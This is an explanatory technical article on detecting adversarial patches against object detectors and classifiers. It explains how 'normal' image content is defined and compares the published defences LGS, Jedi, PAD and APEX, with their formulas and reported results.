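# Detecting adversarial patches as out-of-context image content: how "normal" is defined and where detection fails

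## What is an adversarial patch, and in what sense is it out of context?

An adversarial patch is a confined, visible pattern optimised to make a vision model give a wrong output when it appears in an image. It can be a sticker, a poster, a shirt print or a block of pixels pasted into a digital file. Much of the research concerns object detectors, which are models that draw boxes around the objects in an image and name their classes. Many defences try to detect the patch as an anomaly, meaning content that does not fit the surrounding image or scene. Most of the difficulty lies in defining what does fit.

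### How a patch hides a person

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a square patch on cardboard, about 40 cm on a side, and filmed people holding it in front of their bodies. The patch targeted YOLOv2, a detector that processes the whole image in a single pass. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid and outputs five candidate boxes for each cell. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class, such as person or dog. The detector discards candidates with low scores. Without the patch, a box around a pedestrian scores high on objectness and on "person", so the system reports a person.

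The researchers left the detector unchanged and optimised only the patch's pixels, over many photographs of different people, to lower the objectness score. When the score falls below the threshold, the box around the person disappears, though a human viewer still sees someone holding a strange piece of cardboard.

On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the best patch cut the detector's recall (the share of people it finds) from 100% to 26.46%. The starting figure is 100% because the researchers treated the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the correct answer. A patch of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop. The attack often failed when the patch was off-centre on the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture.

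The idea came from image classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a small printed sticker beside the banana, the same classifier labelled the picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks had changed the pixels of one particular image by amounts too small to see. By allowing the change to be visible, Brown and colleagues could make a pattern that works in almost any scene, so the attacker need not know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects present. They argued that a classifier must choose one label, so it learns to pick the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker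 lay and to handle the rest of the picture as before. This did not hold for patches optimised against detectors. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), describes one that can sit anywhere in the frame and makes the detector miss every object in it.

### The patch equation and the attacker's goals

Papers on attack and defence write the attacked image in one line:

x′ = m ⊙ p + (1 − m) ⊙ x

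Here x is the clean scene, p is the patch after any rotation, scaling and positioning, and m is a mask the size of the image that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch completely replaces the scene's pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *DetectorGuard* (2021) both use this form. *DetectorGuard* also distinguishes patches that lie over the victim object, close to it or far away.

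The equation limits where the attacker can change the image but not what p contains. The area is usually small. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) tests, among other cases, a square covering 2% of the image's pixels on top of the victim object and a rectangle covering 1% placed far from it. The attacker also usually finishes the pattern before the image is captured, so p does not depend on x. Much of the work on detection exploits that independence. For a printed patch the equation is only an approximation, because one camera films the patch and its surroundings together, through the same lens and in the same light.

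Attackers pursue three goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, as with the pedestrian. An altering attack makes it mislabel an object, for example by reporting a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) defines the same three goals under slightly different names, and *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) sorts earlier attacks in much the same way. The goal determines what evidence a defender has. Altering and appearing attacks put a false label into the output, where software can examine it. A hiding attack leaves no label to examine, so the only evidence is the cardboard patch in the image and the missing detection of the person.

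### Patches as anomalies

Anomaly detection, the search for patterns in data that depart from expected behaviour, long predates adversarial patches. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), the field's best-known survey, distinguishes three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly stands out against the rest of the data, such as a card payment far larger than the customer's usual spending. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context, such as a temperature of 35°F in summer, which would be normal in winter. A collective anomaly is a group of values that are unusual together but ordinary individually, such as a low reading in an electrocardiogram that lasts too long.

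A patch can be any of these kinds of anomaly. A square of garish noise that resembles nothing in ordinary photographs is a point anomaly if the unit of comparison is the whole square. If the unit is a single pixel, the square is a collective anomaly, because each pixel's colour is common on its own. Attackers can also constrain a patch to look like a dog or a flower. Such a patch is at most a contextual anomaly, since dogs and flowers are normal things to photograph.

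For contextual anomalies, Chandola and colleagues separate the attributes that fix the context, such as the month, from those that describe behaviour, such as the temperature. They point out that whoever poses the problem has to specify the context. This is easy for temperatures, but the context for a region of a photograph might be the pixels just outside its edge, the objects nearby or the whole street. The same patch can be anomalous under one of these choices and normal under another.

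A defender can also learn what attacks look like and let everything else pass, without defining what is normal. Computer security calls this misuse detection and has long used it alongside anomaly detection, which defines the normal and flags everything else. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) learns the attacks by adding an "adversarial patch" class to YOLOv2, trained using a collection of 200 patches, so that the detector can draw separate boxes around the pedestrian and the patch. Jing and colleagues object that defences trained on known patches fail against types absent from the training data. The objection is reasonable, but part of the problem may be limited training data. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, assembled 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. They report that training on these images improved existing defences by 15.09%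 on average in a standard accuracy score, and also helped against attacks that were not in the training set.

Anomaly detection can catch new kinds of attack because it does not rely on a list of known ones, but it can also flag harmless novelties. Attackers also try to make their anomalies look normal, which Chandola and colleagues list among the field's basic difficulties.

### Two meanings of "out of context"

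Papers on this subject use "context" in two senses. In the first, a region is out of context when its pixels do not match the image around it. Jing and colleagues argue that a patch enters the image as a separate component, so the surroundings carry no information about its content. The patch may also differ in image quality because it went through a different camera, generation process or compression.

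In the other sense, an object is out of context when it does not belong in the scene. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, give the example of an elephant in a room. Such an object looks normal in isolation and is unusual only because of what surrounds it. An object can clash with a scene in several ways. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) uses rendered apartment scenes in which familiar objects rest on unlikely surfaces, float at half the height of the apartment, or are two, three or four times their proper size.

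Either kind of mismatch can occur without the other. Many unedited photographs contain unusual combinations of objects. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, counted how often pairs of object classes share an image in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and corrected for how common each class is. They then collected real COCO photographs in which an object appears with atypical partners, such as a skateboard with a cat or a cow with a clock. Recognition models scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower on these than on photographs with typical partners, depending on the model family, and greater scale did not reliably remove the gap. So the models a defender might use to judge whether an object belongs in a scene are less reliable when the object seems out of place.

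*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides examples of the converse case, in which the pixels are foreign but the scene makes sense. The researchers replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object from an image generator. Three large vision-language models then judged whether the new object fitted the scene by location, size and co-occurrence with the other objects, and were told to ignore image quality. All three agreed on 73,929 images. In 64,879 of those the object was out of context, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose the replacement class at random. In the other 9,050 the object fitted, although its pixels came from a generator. Human annotators agreed with the models on 95.10% of a sample of 1,000.

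The pedestrian with the cardboard belongs with those 9,050. People often carry posters, boxes and shopping bags down streets, so a printed square fits a street scene, but its pattern is unrelated to the coat behind it.

In an altering attack, the detector's label may be what is out of context. Li and colleagues use the example of a stop sign with stickers on it that a model classifies as a speed limit sign. A stop sign belongs at a crossing with zebra stripes and a stop line, but a speed limit sign would look wrong there. Checking labels against the scene depends on the false label being implausible. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) presents a checker, SCENE-BERT, that caught a bird mislabeled as a boat and a horse mislabeled as a dining table, but could not catch a bus mislabeled as a car, because a car fits wherever a bus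 does. The paper argues that such mistakes tend to do less harm, since a vehicle is unlikely to drive into a bus it has mistaken for a car. That argument is fair for the bus but does not extend to the hidden pedestrian, whose absence from the list of objects breaks no rule of co-occurrence.

### Three references for normal

Whatever a detector compares a region with is its reference for normal. Existing defences draw on three.

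A defender can define "normal" from a set of clean images by measuring some property of ordinary photographs, such as how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and then flag regions where the value is unusual. According to Zheng and colleagues, LGS, an early defence, assumes that patches vary more intensely from pixel to pixel than clean images do. Such a defence would flag the cardboard in the street if its print is busier than ordinary street textures, but it may also flag a loudly patterned coat.

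A detector can instead use the rest of the same image as its standard of what is normal, so it needs no collection of clean photographs. Jing and colleagues slide a small window across the picture and compute the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, which measures how many bits of information one region gives about another. They combine this with a test for differences in image quality. The cardboard should stand out because the coat and the pavement give little information about it, but a billboard should stand out for the same reason. Comparison within one image also requires most of that image to be untouched. Chandola and colleagues note more generally that methods that work without training data assume normal instances far outnumber anomalies, and raise many false alarms where that assumption fails.

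The remaining option is to learn what scenes normally contain. Li and colleagues train a separate model for each object class on the appearance, neighbours and background that normally go with it. When the detector reports a speed limit sign, the speed-limit model reconstructs its input, and a poor reconstruction counts as evidence of an attack. To cover hiding attacks, they train one more model on regions that the detector treats as background. Of these approaches, this is the one likely to mistake an unaltered photograph of a cow beside a clock for an attack, because it defines "normal" by objects and their relations.

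### How the experiments measure success

Most of these methods give each pixel, window or object a suspicion score. The scores form a heat map over the image, and a threshold turns the heat map into a mask that marks the suspected patch. The defence can then raise an alarm, or blank out the marked area and run the object detector again. The measures below apply to different stages of this process.

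| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overlap of masks (IoU) | The area that the predicted mask and the true patch share, divided by the area that either covers. 1 is a perfect match and 0 a complete miss. |
| Localisation recall | The share of patches whose position the defence finds. The overlap that counts as a find differs between papers. |
| False positive rate | The share of clean items wrongly flagged. The items may be regions or whole images, and the two rates are not comparable. |
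| ROC-AUC | The probability that a randomly chosen attacked item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5; Li and colleagues report over 0.95 in most of their tests. |
| Average precision (AP) and mAP | AP combines, for one class, how many reported boxes are right and how many real objects the detector finds; mAP is the mean over classes. Patches took one YOLO detector from an mAP of 65.70% to 0.02%, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*. |
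| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. With a defence in place, lower is better for the defender. |

ROC-AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so a camera operator cannot tell from a high value how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use. AP is often reported as AP@0.5, where a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

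The defence that locates patches most accurately doesn't always protect the detector best. Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences that locate or remove patches against hiding attacks on 11 object detectors. Without a defence, average precision (AP) for people averaged 30.74%. NAPGuard produced by far the best masks and raised AP to 75.94%. NutNet's masks were only of average quality, but it reached 76.53% and left attackers with the lowest success rate. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and a well-placed mask can still remove pixels the detector needs to recognise the person. Zheng and colleagues conclude that AP on the attacked objects is the better measure of a defence, so a high localisation score alone is weak evidence that the detector will find the person.

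## Can a patch be recognised by its texture alone?

A patch optimised without constraints on its appearance tends to be garish, with many colours, abrupt changes and no recognisable shapes. The simplest detectors measure texture in one small window at a time and compare it with the texture of clean photographs. They do not need to recognise anything in the picture, and most work without access to the model they protect.

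### Damping steep pixel changes

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that patches concentrate rapid pixel-to-pixel change in one place. Their method, LGS, measures at every pixel how steeply the value x changes in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b:

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

LGS rescales the results to a value g, which is 0 for the flattest pixel in the image and 1 for the steepest. It then goes through the image in overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels. It sets g to 0 in blocks where the average g is 0.1 or less, which leaves them unchanged. In the other blocks, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where λ controls the strength of the damping and negative factors are set to 0. At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting in the experiments, a pixel with g = 0.2 in one of these blocks keeps 54% of its value, and a pixel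 with g above about 0.43 turns black. The method therefore darkens steep regions more than it smooths them, despite its name. LGS works in blocks to protect ordinary edges, because damping the whole image reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures too much.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier that was 75.61% accurate on the clean images. They attacked it with LaVAN, which optimises a separate small patch for each image. A patch covering about 2% of the picture cut accuracy to 11.00%, and LGS raised it to 70.90%. With a patch covering about 4%, accuracy was 0.78% without LGS and 69.37% with it. LGS also lowered accuracy on clean images to 71.05%. A weaker setting, λ = 1.5, gave 72.72% on clean images but only 55.67% under the larger patch.

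The defence also worked fairly well against an attack designed to account for it, which succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images, compared with 88% when there was no defence. But the researchers placed the patches along the borders of the images, where they seldom covered the main object, so darkening the patch area removed little that the classifier needed. A patch on a pedestrian's chest is harder to handle because the object detector still has to find the person around a dark square.

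An LGS score also depends on the rest of the picture. The steepest gradient anywhere in the image sets the top of the scale for g, so the same patch can score lower beside a sharp black-and-white sign than in front of a plain wall.

### Entropy in bits

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, replaced steepness with local entropy, the unpredictability of the pixel values inside a small window. For a greyscale window the formula is

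H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have grey level i, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Levels that do not occur add nothing to the sum. A window of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits.

In a window that is half black and half white, both shares are ½ and log₂ ½ is −1, so the entropy is H = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If the split is 90% to 10%, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits, because guessing the more common tone is usually right. In a window where all 256 grey levels are equally common, each share is 1/256 and its logarithm is −8, so H = 256 × (1/256) × 8 = 8 bits, the maximum for greyscale. The 1-bit and 8-bit results can be read as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the grey level of a randomly chosen pixel in each window.

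The maximum entropy also depends on the size of the window. An 8 × 8 pixel window contains only 64 values, so its entropy cannot exceed 6 bits. Entropies are therefore comparable only between windows of the same size.

### Why optimised patches score high

Before building their defence, Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50 × 50 pixel crops from natural images with crops of the same size from adversarial patches, some their own and some from other papers. Mean entropy was at least about 30% higher in the patch crops. The two entropy distributions still overlapped slightly because natural images vary so much.

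They also tracked a patch's entropy as it was optimised with the method of Brown and colleagues. The patch began as a uniform image, but its entropy soon passed the average for crops of natural images and ended close to that of random noise. The researchers conjecture that this happens because a patch has to work in many different pictures while occupying a small area, so it must pack a lot of information into few pixels. They say their experiments support this but that it still needs a theoretical proof.

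High entropy alone does not make a patch work. Random noise has more entropy than any photograph, yet the noise patch that Thys and colleagues tried barely affected their person detector. In *Traversing the subspace of adversarial patches* (2025), Bayer, Becker and colleagues tested 100 random-noise patches and 100 plain grey ones on an image with a newer detector, YOLOv7, and both kinds did comparatively little damage. They also compressed working patches to a few numbers and rebuilt them. The copies closely resembled the originals but were far weaker as attacks. So the effect of a patch depends on details of its pattern that an entropy score does not capture. High entropy is a common side effect of optimising a patch, and a defence that relies on it works only as long as attackers keep producing high-entropy patches.

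This also explains why Jedi flags only windows with unusually high entropy. A detector built purely on clean statistics might also flag windows that are too plain. Ignoring low entropy builds knowledge about attacks into what is otherwise a model of normal images.

### How Jedi finds and removes a patch

Jedi slides a window across the image, computes the entropy at each position and applies a threshold to the resulting heat map. Because a single fixed threshold suited some images and failed on others, Tarchoun and colleagues let it vary:

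threshold = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image) × σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images from the same dataset or application. The tolerance weight reflects how much risk the operator accepts. The image weight shifts the threshold according to the entropy of the image being checked.

As an invented example, suppose clean windows average 5.0 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the operator sets the tolerance weight to 1.0. A photograph that is mostly sky might get an image weight of −0.5, which gives a threshold of 5.0 + (1.0 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 5.4 bits. A forest might get +1.0, which gives 5.0 + (1.0 + 1.0) × 0.8 = 6.6 bits. A patch at 7.0 bits exceeds both thresholds. The forest threshold avoids flagging leaves at 6.2 bits but also misses a patch at 6.3 bits, both of which the sky threshold would flag.

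Jedi defines normal partly from a set of clean images, which supply the mean and standard deviation, and partly from the picture being checked, which supplies the image weight. An operator who moves the camera from a corridor to a park has to collect new clean images, because the old mean would no longer describe ordinary image windows in the new scene.

The thresholded map may cover only parts of the patch, and it usually includes hits elsewhere. Jedi deletes the small, scattered hits. According to Tarchoun and colleagues, natural regions of high entropy are mostly edges, which produce hits of this kind, whereas a patch produces a dense cluster.

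An autoencoder then completes the outline. This type of neural network squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it, which makes it useful for filling in incomplete shapes. Jedi's has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. The researchers trained it on masks showing the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches, so it can turn a few separate fragments into a solid patch-shaped mask. It learns what outline to expect but not what a patch looks like inside, so it could reconstruct an unusual outline badly, even if the patch has high entropy.

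Finally, Jedi inpaints the masked area, working inwards from the boundary and replacing each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels from outside the mask. The inpainting only has to remove the pattern and leave something plausible, even if it doesn't recover what was behind the patch. The original model then runs on the repaired image without retraining.

### Results on noise-like patches

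Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the predicted mask overlapped the true patch with an IoU above 0.5. Jedi located about nine in ten noise-like patches.

| Images and attack | Located by Jedi | Located by LGS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LaVAN patches | 87.20% | 44.50% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 (everyday photographs), patch by the method of Brown and colleagues | 90.71% | 34.30% |
| CASIA (people filmed indoors), patch by the method of Thys and colleagues | 93.49% | 57.25% |

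The comparison is slightly unfair to LGS, which darkens the parts of a patch with the steepest gradients and was never meant to trace its whole outline. But Jedi also did better when judged by the protected model's output. On ImageNet, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 74.10% to 39.26%, and Jedi raised it to 64.34%.

With object detectors, how well Jedi worked depended heavily on the setting. On the indoor CASIA footage, average precision fell from 91.47% to 39.60% under attack and rose to 88.21% with Jedi, recovering about 94% of the loss. On INRIA, a set of outdoor photographs of people, it fell from 53.22% to 12.17% and rose only to 28.03%, recovering about 39%. Tarchoun and colleagues chose INRIA as an uncontrolled, high-entropy environment. Streets and trees make a busy patch less conspicuous, so indoor footage from a fixed setting is close to the best case for this kind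 of method.

On ImageNet, Jedi spoiled only 2.77% of predictions for images in which a patch was present but had failed to fool the classifier. This is therefore not a false positive rate for clean images, which make up nearly all of what a camera records.

*An information-theoretic perspective of physical adversarial patches* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, examines the failures more closely. Many of the cases that defeated Jedi also defeated other defences, and these shared failures had high entropy. A revised version, Adaptive Jedi, handles such outliers differently and improved performance by up to 9% on challenging images, but it still uses the same underlying measurement.

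### What a histogram leaves out

The entropy formula uses only the histogram, the count of pixels at each grey level, and not the pixels' positions. Shuffling the pixels in a window would therefore destroy the picture without changing its entropy.

A window 32 pixels wide that brightens by one grey level per column, as a softly lit wall might, contains 32 equally common levels, so its entropy is 5 bits. Shuffling its pixels into speckle leaves the entropy unchanged. Fine black-and-white stripes look very busy, but they contain only two tones, so their entropy is 1 bit. LGS compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours, so it would score the wall low and both the speckle and the stripes high. Entropy measures how many tones a window contains and how evenly they occur, so "busyness" is only a rough name for it.

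Jedi's entropy measure does not capture the kind of predictability used to justify it. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that natural images are predictable in that anyone who sees part of a photograph can often guess the missing part. This is true, but such guesses rely on relations between places in the image. Histogram entropy measures how hard it is to guess a pixel drawn at random from the window without knowing the pixels beside it.

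The entropy of a window also doesn't depend on what lies outside it. A square of gravel has the same entropy on a road, where it belongs, as on the front of a coat. LGS has almost the same limitation, since it compares neighbouring pixels only to measure how steep the gradient is, not to check whether one region continues another. Both methods detect unusual texture, which often coincides with content that does not fit. The later stages of Jedi narrow the search to compact clusters with a plausible outline, which removes many stray edges but would not remove a flower bed or a densely printed poster.

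Attackers could respond by lowering the patch's entropy, but when Tarchoun and colleagues tried this, the patches lost most of their ability to mislead a classifier. On the INRIA dataset, however, Jedi located far fewer patches when they were made to look natural.

### Edges, pairs of pixels and signatures

Other texture measures keep some information about position. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) uses two-dimensional entropy, which is calculated from combinations of each pixel's grey level and the values of its neighbours. Shuffling the pixels in a window changes those combinations, so the softly lit wall and its speckled version get different scores.

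The defence protects person detectors such as YOLO by looking for a signature that known patches share. The signature combines high entropy in a region with a high score from Guided Grad-CAM, a technique that traces a model's output back to the pixels that influenced it most. Requiring both makes sense because a busy hedge may have high entropy but little influence on the detector. Unlike Jedi, this approach needs access to the model's internals. It is also closer to misuse detection than to anomaly detection, so a patch optimised to avoid the signature may escape.

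Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023), in *Adversarial Patch Detection and Mitigation by Detecting High Entropy Regions*, treat a patch as a region crowded with edges and fine detail, and find it with edge detection. They tested the method on part of COCO and part of APRICOT, a collection of photographs in which printed patches appear in real scenes. On the images with patches, they report an IoU of over 88%. This is encouraging because the patches had been printed and photographed, which blurs fine detail. But because these images were known to contain a patch, the result does not show how often the method would mistake a bookshelf or a brick wall for one.

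Two of the same researchers continued the work in *Signals Are All You Need* (Bunzel, Frick and colleagues, 2024). One version of their detector uses Haralick features, classic texture statistics computed from how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. The other uses Error Level Analysis, a forensic technique that re-saves an image with lossy compression and examines how much each region changes. Both versions then outline the suspicious region and fill it in.

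On digitally inserted patches, the compression-based version was 93% accurate on ImageNet pictures and 86% accurate on photographs of faces with adversarial stickers. The texture version reached 86% and 67%. On real-world photographs from APRICOT and COCO, the compression-based version reached 80% and the texture version 81%, so each was wrong about one time in five. The texture version's 67% on faces is probably so low because the tests included smooth patches as well as heavily textured ones, and a smooth sticker has little texture to measure, even when it looks nothing like the face underneath.

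## Can a patch be recognised by comparing it with the rest of the image?

LGS and Jedi score the texture of each window almost independently of its surroundings. Other defences define what is normal by the rest of the image, so a single bright umbrella on a grey street can look as suspicious as a patch.

### Shared information and image quality

PAD, the defence by Jing and colleagues, looks for regions that are unrelated to their surroundings (semantic independence) and differ from them in image quality (spatial heterogeneity). Jing and colleagues say that all patches have both properties, whatever their appearance, shape, size or position. PAD computes a separate heat map for each property.

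For the first map, it uses mutual information. For two regions A and B, this is

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If B gives no help in guessing A, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is 0. PAD estimates it from the pixels:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of grey levels. p(a,b) is the share of pixel pairs with level a in the first window and level b in the second, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares of those levels in their respective windows. If the windows are unrelated, p(a,b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm is 0. If the same vertical stripes run through both windows, a dark pixel in one predicts a dark pixel in the other and the sum is positive.

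PAD compares each window with the four same-sized windows above, below, left and right of it. It uses the average of the four results as the window's value in the heat map.

The second map relies on a side effect of JPEG compression. JPEG describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. Larger steps give smaller files but poorer images. Compressing the image again with the same step changes little, because the strengths are already multiples of it. For example, suppose a pattern has strength 37 and the step is 10. The first compression rounds 37 to 40. Compressing again with step 10 leaves the strength at 40, but using step 7 changes it to 42.

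PAD therefore re-saves the picture at different quality settings and records how much each pixel changes:

D = (1/c) Σ (f − f′)²

f and f′ are the pixel's values before and after re-saving, and c is the number of colour channels. When the setting is close to the scene's own quality, the scene changes least and a patch of different quality stands out, but when it is close to the patch's quality, the patch changes least. Jing and colleagues do not explain how PAD combines the settings, which matters because the defender knows neither quality in advance.

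### From two heat maps to one mask

PAD rescales both maps to the range 0 to 255, averages them and keeps the highest fifth of the values. This threshold adapts to each image, so it needs none of the clean-image statistics that Jedi uses. However, some values always pass, even in an image without a patch. According to Jing and colleagues, the values kept in clean images are usually scattered, and the next step removes most of them.

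That step shrinks the marked areas and then regrows them, which removes specks and thin bridges. PAD then does the reverse to fill small holes, and finishes by shrinking and regrowing the areas again at a larger scale. Jing and colleagues explain in their supplement that the basic unit is one eightieth of the image's shorter side, and that the last round uses three times that. If the shorter side is 640 pixels, the last round uses 24 pixels. It would remove any marked area narrower than that, such as a patch held by someone in the distance.

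The areas that survive have ragged outlines. To get cleaner ones, PAD uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model that divides a picture into regions without naming them. If the marked area covers more than half of a SAM region, PAD treats the whole region as a patch and paints it black. SAM needs no training on patches, but the result depends on where it draws the boundaries. A cardboard square in front of a plain coat has obvious edges, but if SAM merged the two, PAD could only black out both or leave both.

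Simply painting the area black worked better than the inpainting method used in Jedi in most of the comparisons that Jing and colleagues ran.

### PAD on noise-like and printable patches

Jing and colleagues tested PAD on the 288 test images of the INRIA pedestrian dataset. One attack, DPatch, puts a square of optimised noise in the top left corner of the image. Another pastes a printable patch, made by the method of Thys and colleagues, onto almost every visible pedestrian. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN, which scored 96.13% on the clean images. SAC, one of the defences compared, is a segmentation network trained to outline noise-like patches.

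| Defence | Noise square in the corner (100 × 100 pixels) | Printable patch on pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84% | 50.37% |
| LGS | 96.06% | 75.34% |
| SAC | 96.16% | 80.70% |
| Jedi | 94.20% | 61.40% |
| PAD | 96.26% | 84.55% |

The defences differ little on the corner test, because the noise is conspicuous and covering a corner rarely hides a pedestrian. The printable patches are more informative because a defence has to remove them without losing the person behind them. PAD did best on these patches, though its lead over SAC on this detector was only about four points. On YOLOv5s, a single-pass detector, the same type of patch cut mAP to 28.47%. PAD restored it to 84.01% and SAC to 74.21%, while LGS reduced it further, to 18.19%.

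PAD barely affected detection on clean images, lowering mAP by at most 0.36 points on any of the five detectors. But its protection was weaker on everyday photographs. Jing and colleagues report that under T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, PAD raised mAP from 17.05% to 74.93% on INRIA, but only from 10.56% to 30.93% on photographs of people from COCO. Jedi, the next best defence on the COCO photographs, reached 15.32%.

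For localisation, Jing and colleagues counted a patch as found if the predicted mask covered at least half of its area. By this measure, PAD found all the corner squares and between 64.51% and 86.24% of the printable patches, depending on the version. The criterion does not penalise oversized masks, so they report it together with mAP.

In the same test, Jedi found only 9.38% of the smaller corner squares (75 × 75 pixels), yet it raised mAP to 94.15%. Removing less than half of a patch was apparently enough to disable it. Jing and colleagues suspect that Jedi's recall was low because its entropy statistics are difficult to adjust. Tarchoun and colleagues had located about nine in ten noise-like patches in their own tests, so a defence that needs such adjustment can perform very differently when other researchers run it.

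Jing and colleagues also ran PAD with only one of its two maps. Against a printable patch on YOLOv8n, mAP was 56.7% without a defence, 78.6% with mutual information alone, 86.3% with recompression alone and 87.5% with both. Against another version of the patch, mAP was slightly higher with recompression alone (89.8%) than with both (88.9%).

When a patch is pasted into a digital file, most of the benefit comes from recompression. This may reflect the test as much as the patches, because a pasted patch never passed through the camera that took the photograph. Jing and colleagues argue that mutual information matters more for printed patches, but their evidence for ranking the two is thin. On the APRICOT photographs, attacks on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 3.03% of cases with mutual information alone, 4.54% with recompression alone and 2.27% with both. On the other four detectors, the success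 rates with each map alone differed by at most 0.9 percentage points, and on one of them no attack succeeded with either map.

### Small patches and signal dilution

PAD computes its thresholds over the whole image, which is a disadvantage when the patch is small, because the background contributes so many pixels that the patch hardly affects the statistics. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this problem signal dilution in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*. Their defence, APEX, looks for patches only in parts of the image where a patch would matter.

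In an invented example, a patch of 32 × 32 pixels fills 0.33% of a 640 × 480 image. A threshold that keeps the top 15% of pixels would select an area 45 times the size of the patch, so most of the selected pixels would have to be background. In a crop of 120 × 160 pixels around one person, the same patch fills 5.3% of the area, and the top 15% is less than three times the size of the patch.

To find the crops, APEX collects every box for the protected class that the object detector scores above 0.1, well below the usual threshold of about 0.5. A hiding attack pushes the person's score below the usual threshold, but Wang and colleagues argue that it seldom falls as far as 0.1. A box between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore often marks a person whom the patch has hidden from the normal output. APEX merges overlapping boxes and analyses each crop separately.

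The threshold of 0.1 is a compromise. In a preliminary test with YOLOv3, boxes above this threshold covered 96.84% of the people in INRIA and 80.88% of those in COCO. Lowering it to 0.025 raised the COCO figure to 93.59% but produced more boxes to process. At 0.1, nearly one in five people in the COCO photographs had no box, and APEX would not examine the area around them unless it fell inside another person's box. APEX would also miss a patch far from any person, although *ObjectSeeker* includes distant patches among the attacks to defend against.

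APEX computes two heat maps for each crop. For the first, it blurs the crop and measures mutual information between neighbouring windows. Blurring weakens fine natural textures such as leaves, whereas patches tend to keep strong blocks of colour. APEX then adjusts the result by local entropy:

score = E × (1 + 0.5 × H)

E is the mutual information score, and H is the entropy of the unblurred image around that point, rescaled from 0 at the flattest spot to 1 at the busiest. The flattest spot keeps its score, and the busiest spot's score is multiplied by 1.5. Wang and colleagues add this weighting because flat areas have low mutual information even when they contain no patch.

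The boundary heat map covers patches whose colours or texture resemble the background. APEX measures the steepness and direction of the brightness gradient at three image scales and looks for abrupt changes in either, such as those at the rim of a pasted square. It averages the two maps, keeps the top 15% of values and removes small isolated areas. If the marked area covers more than 70% of a region from SAM, APEX accepts that region and fills it in with a pretrained inpainting model.

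Wang and colleagues describe APEX as zero-shot because none of its parts needs training on patches. But they chose its settings by trying 625 combinations and keeping the one that located patches best, so the tuning did use some knowledge of attacks.

APEX locates far more noise-like patches than PAD does, but this improves object detection only slightly. With the patch of Thys and colleagues, APEX found 82.42% and PAD 68.94%, counting a patch as found when its IoU with the mask was above 0.5. That attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 43.82%, which APEX raised to 88.46% and PAD to 85.49%. Against T-SEA on YOLOv4, PAD did slightly better, with 78.08% to APEX's 76.57%.

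Wang and colleagues also tested three cases in which dilution should do the most harm: patches smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, patches with irregular outlines, and patches that blend into the background. APEX clearly beat SAC, Jedi and PAD in all three. However, the last test is less demanding than its name suggests. The researchers selected images in which both the patch and the background had high entropy and many edges, but two such regions can still differ in pattern and colour.

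To see what each part of APEX contributes, they removed one at a time. These are the results for noise-like patches:

| Part removed | Localisation recall | False positive rate (images) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.42% | 5.63% | 88.46% |
| Cropping to boxes | 75.66% | 7.92% | 82.59% |
| Blur heat map | 61.90% | 1.31% | 71.36% |
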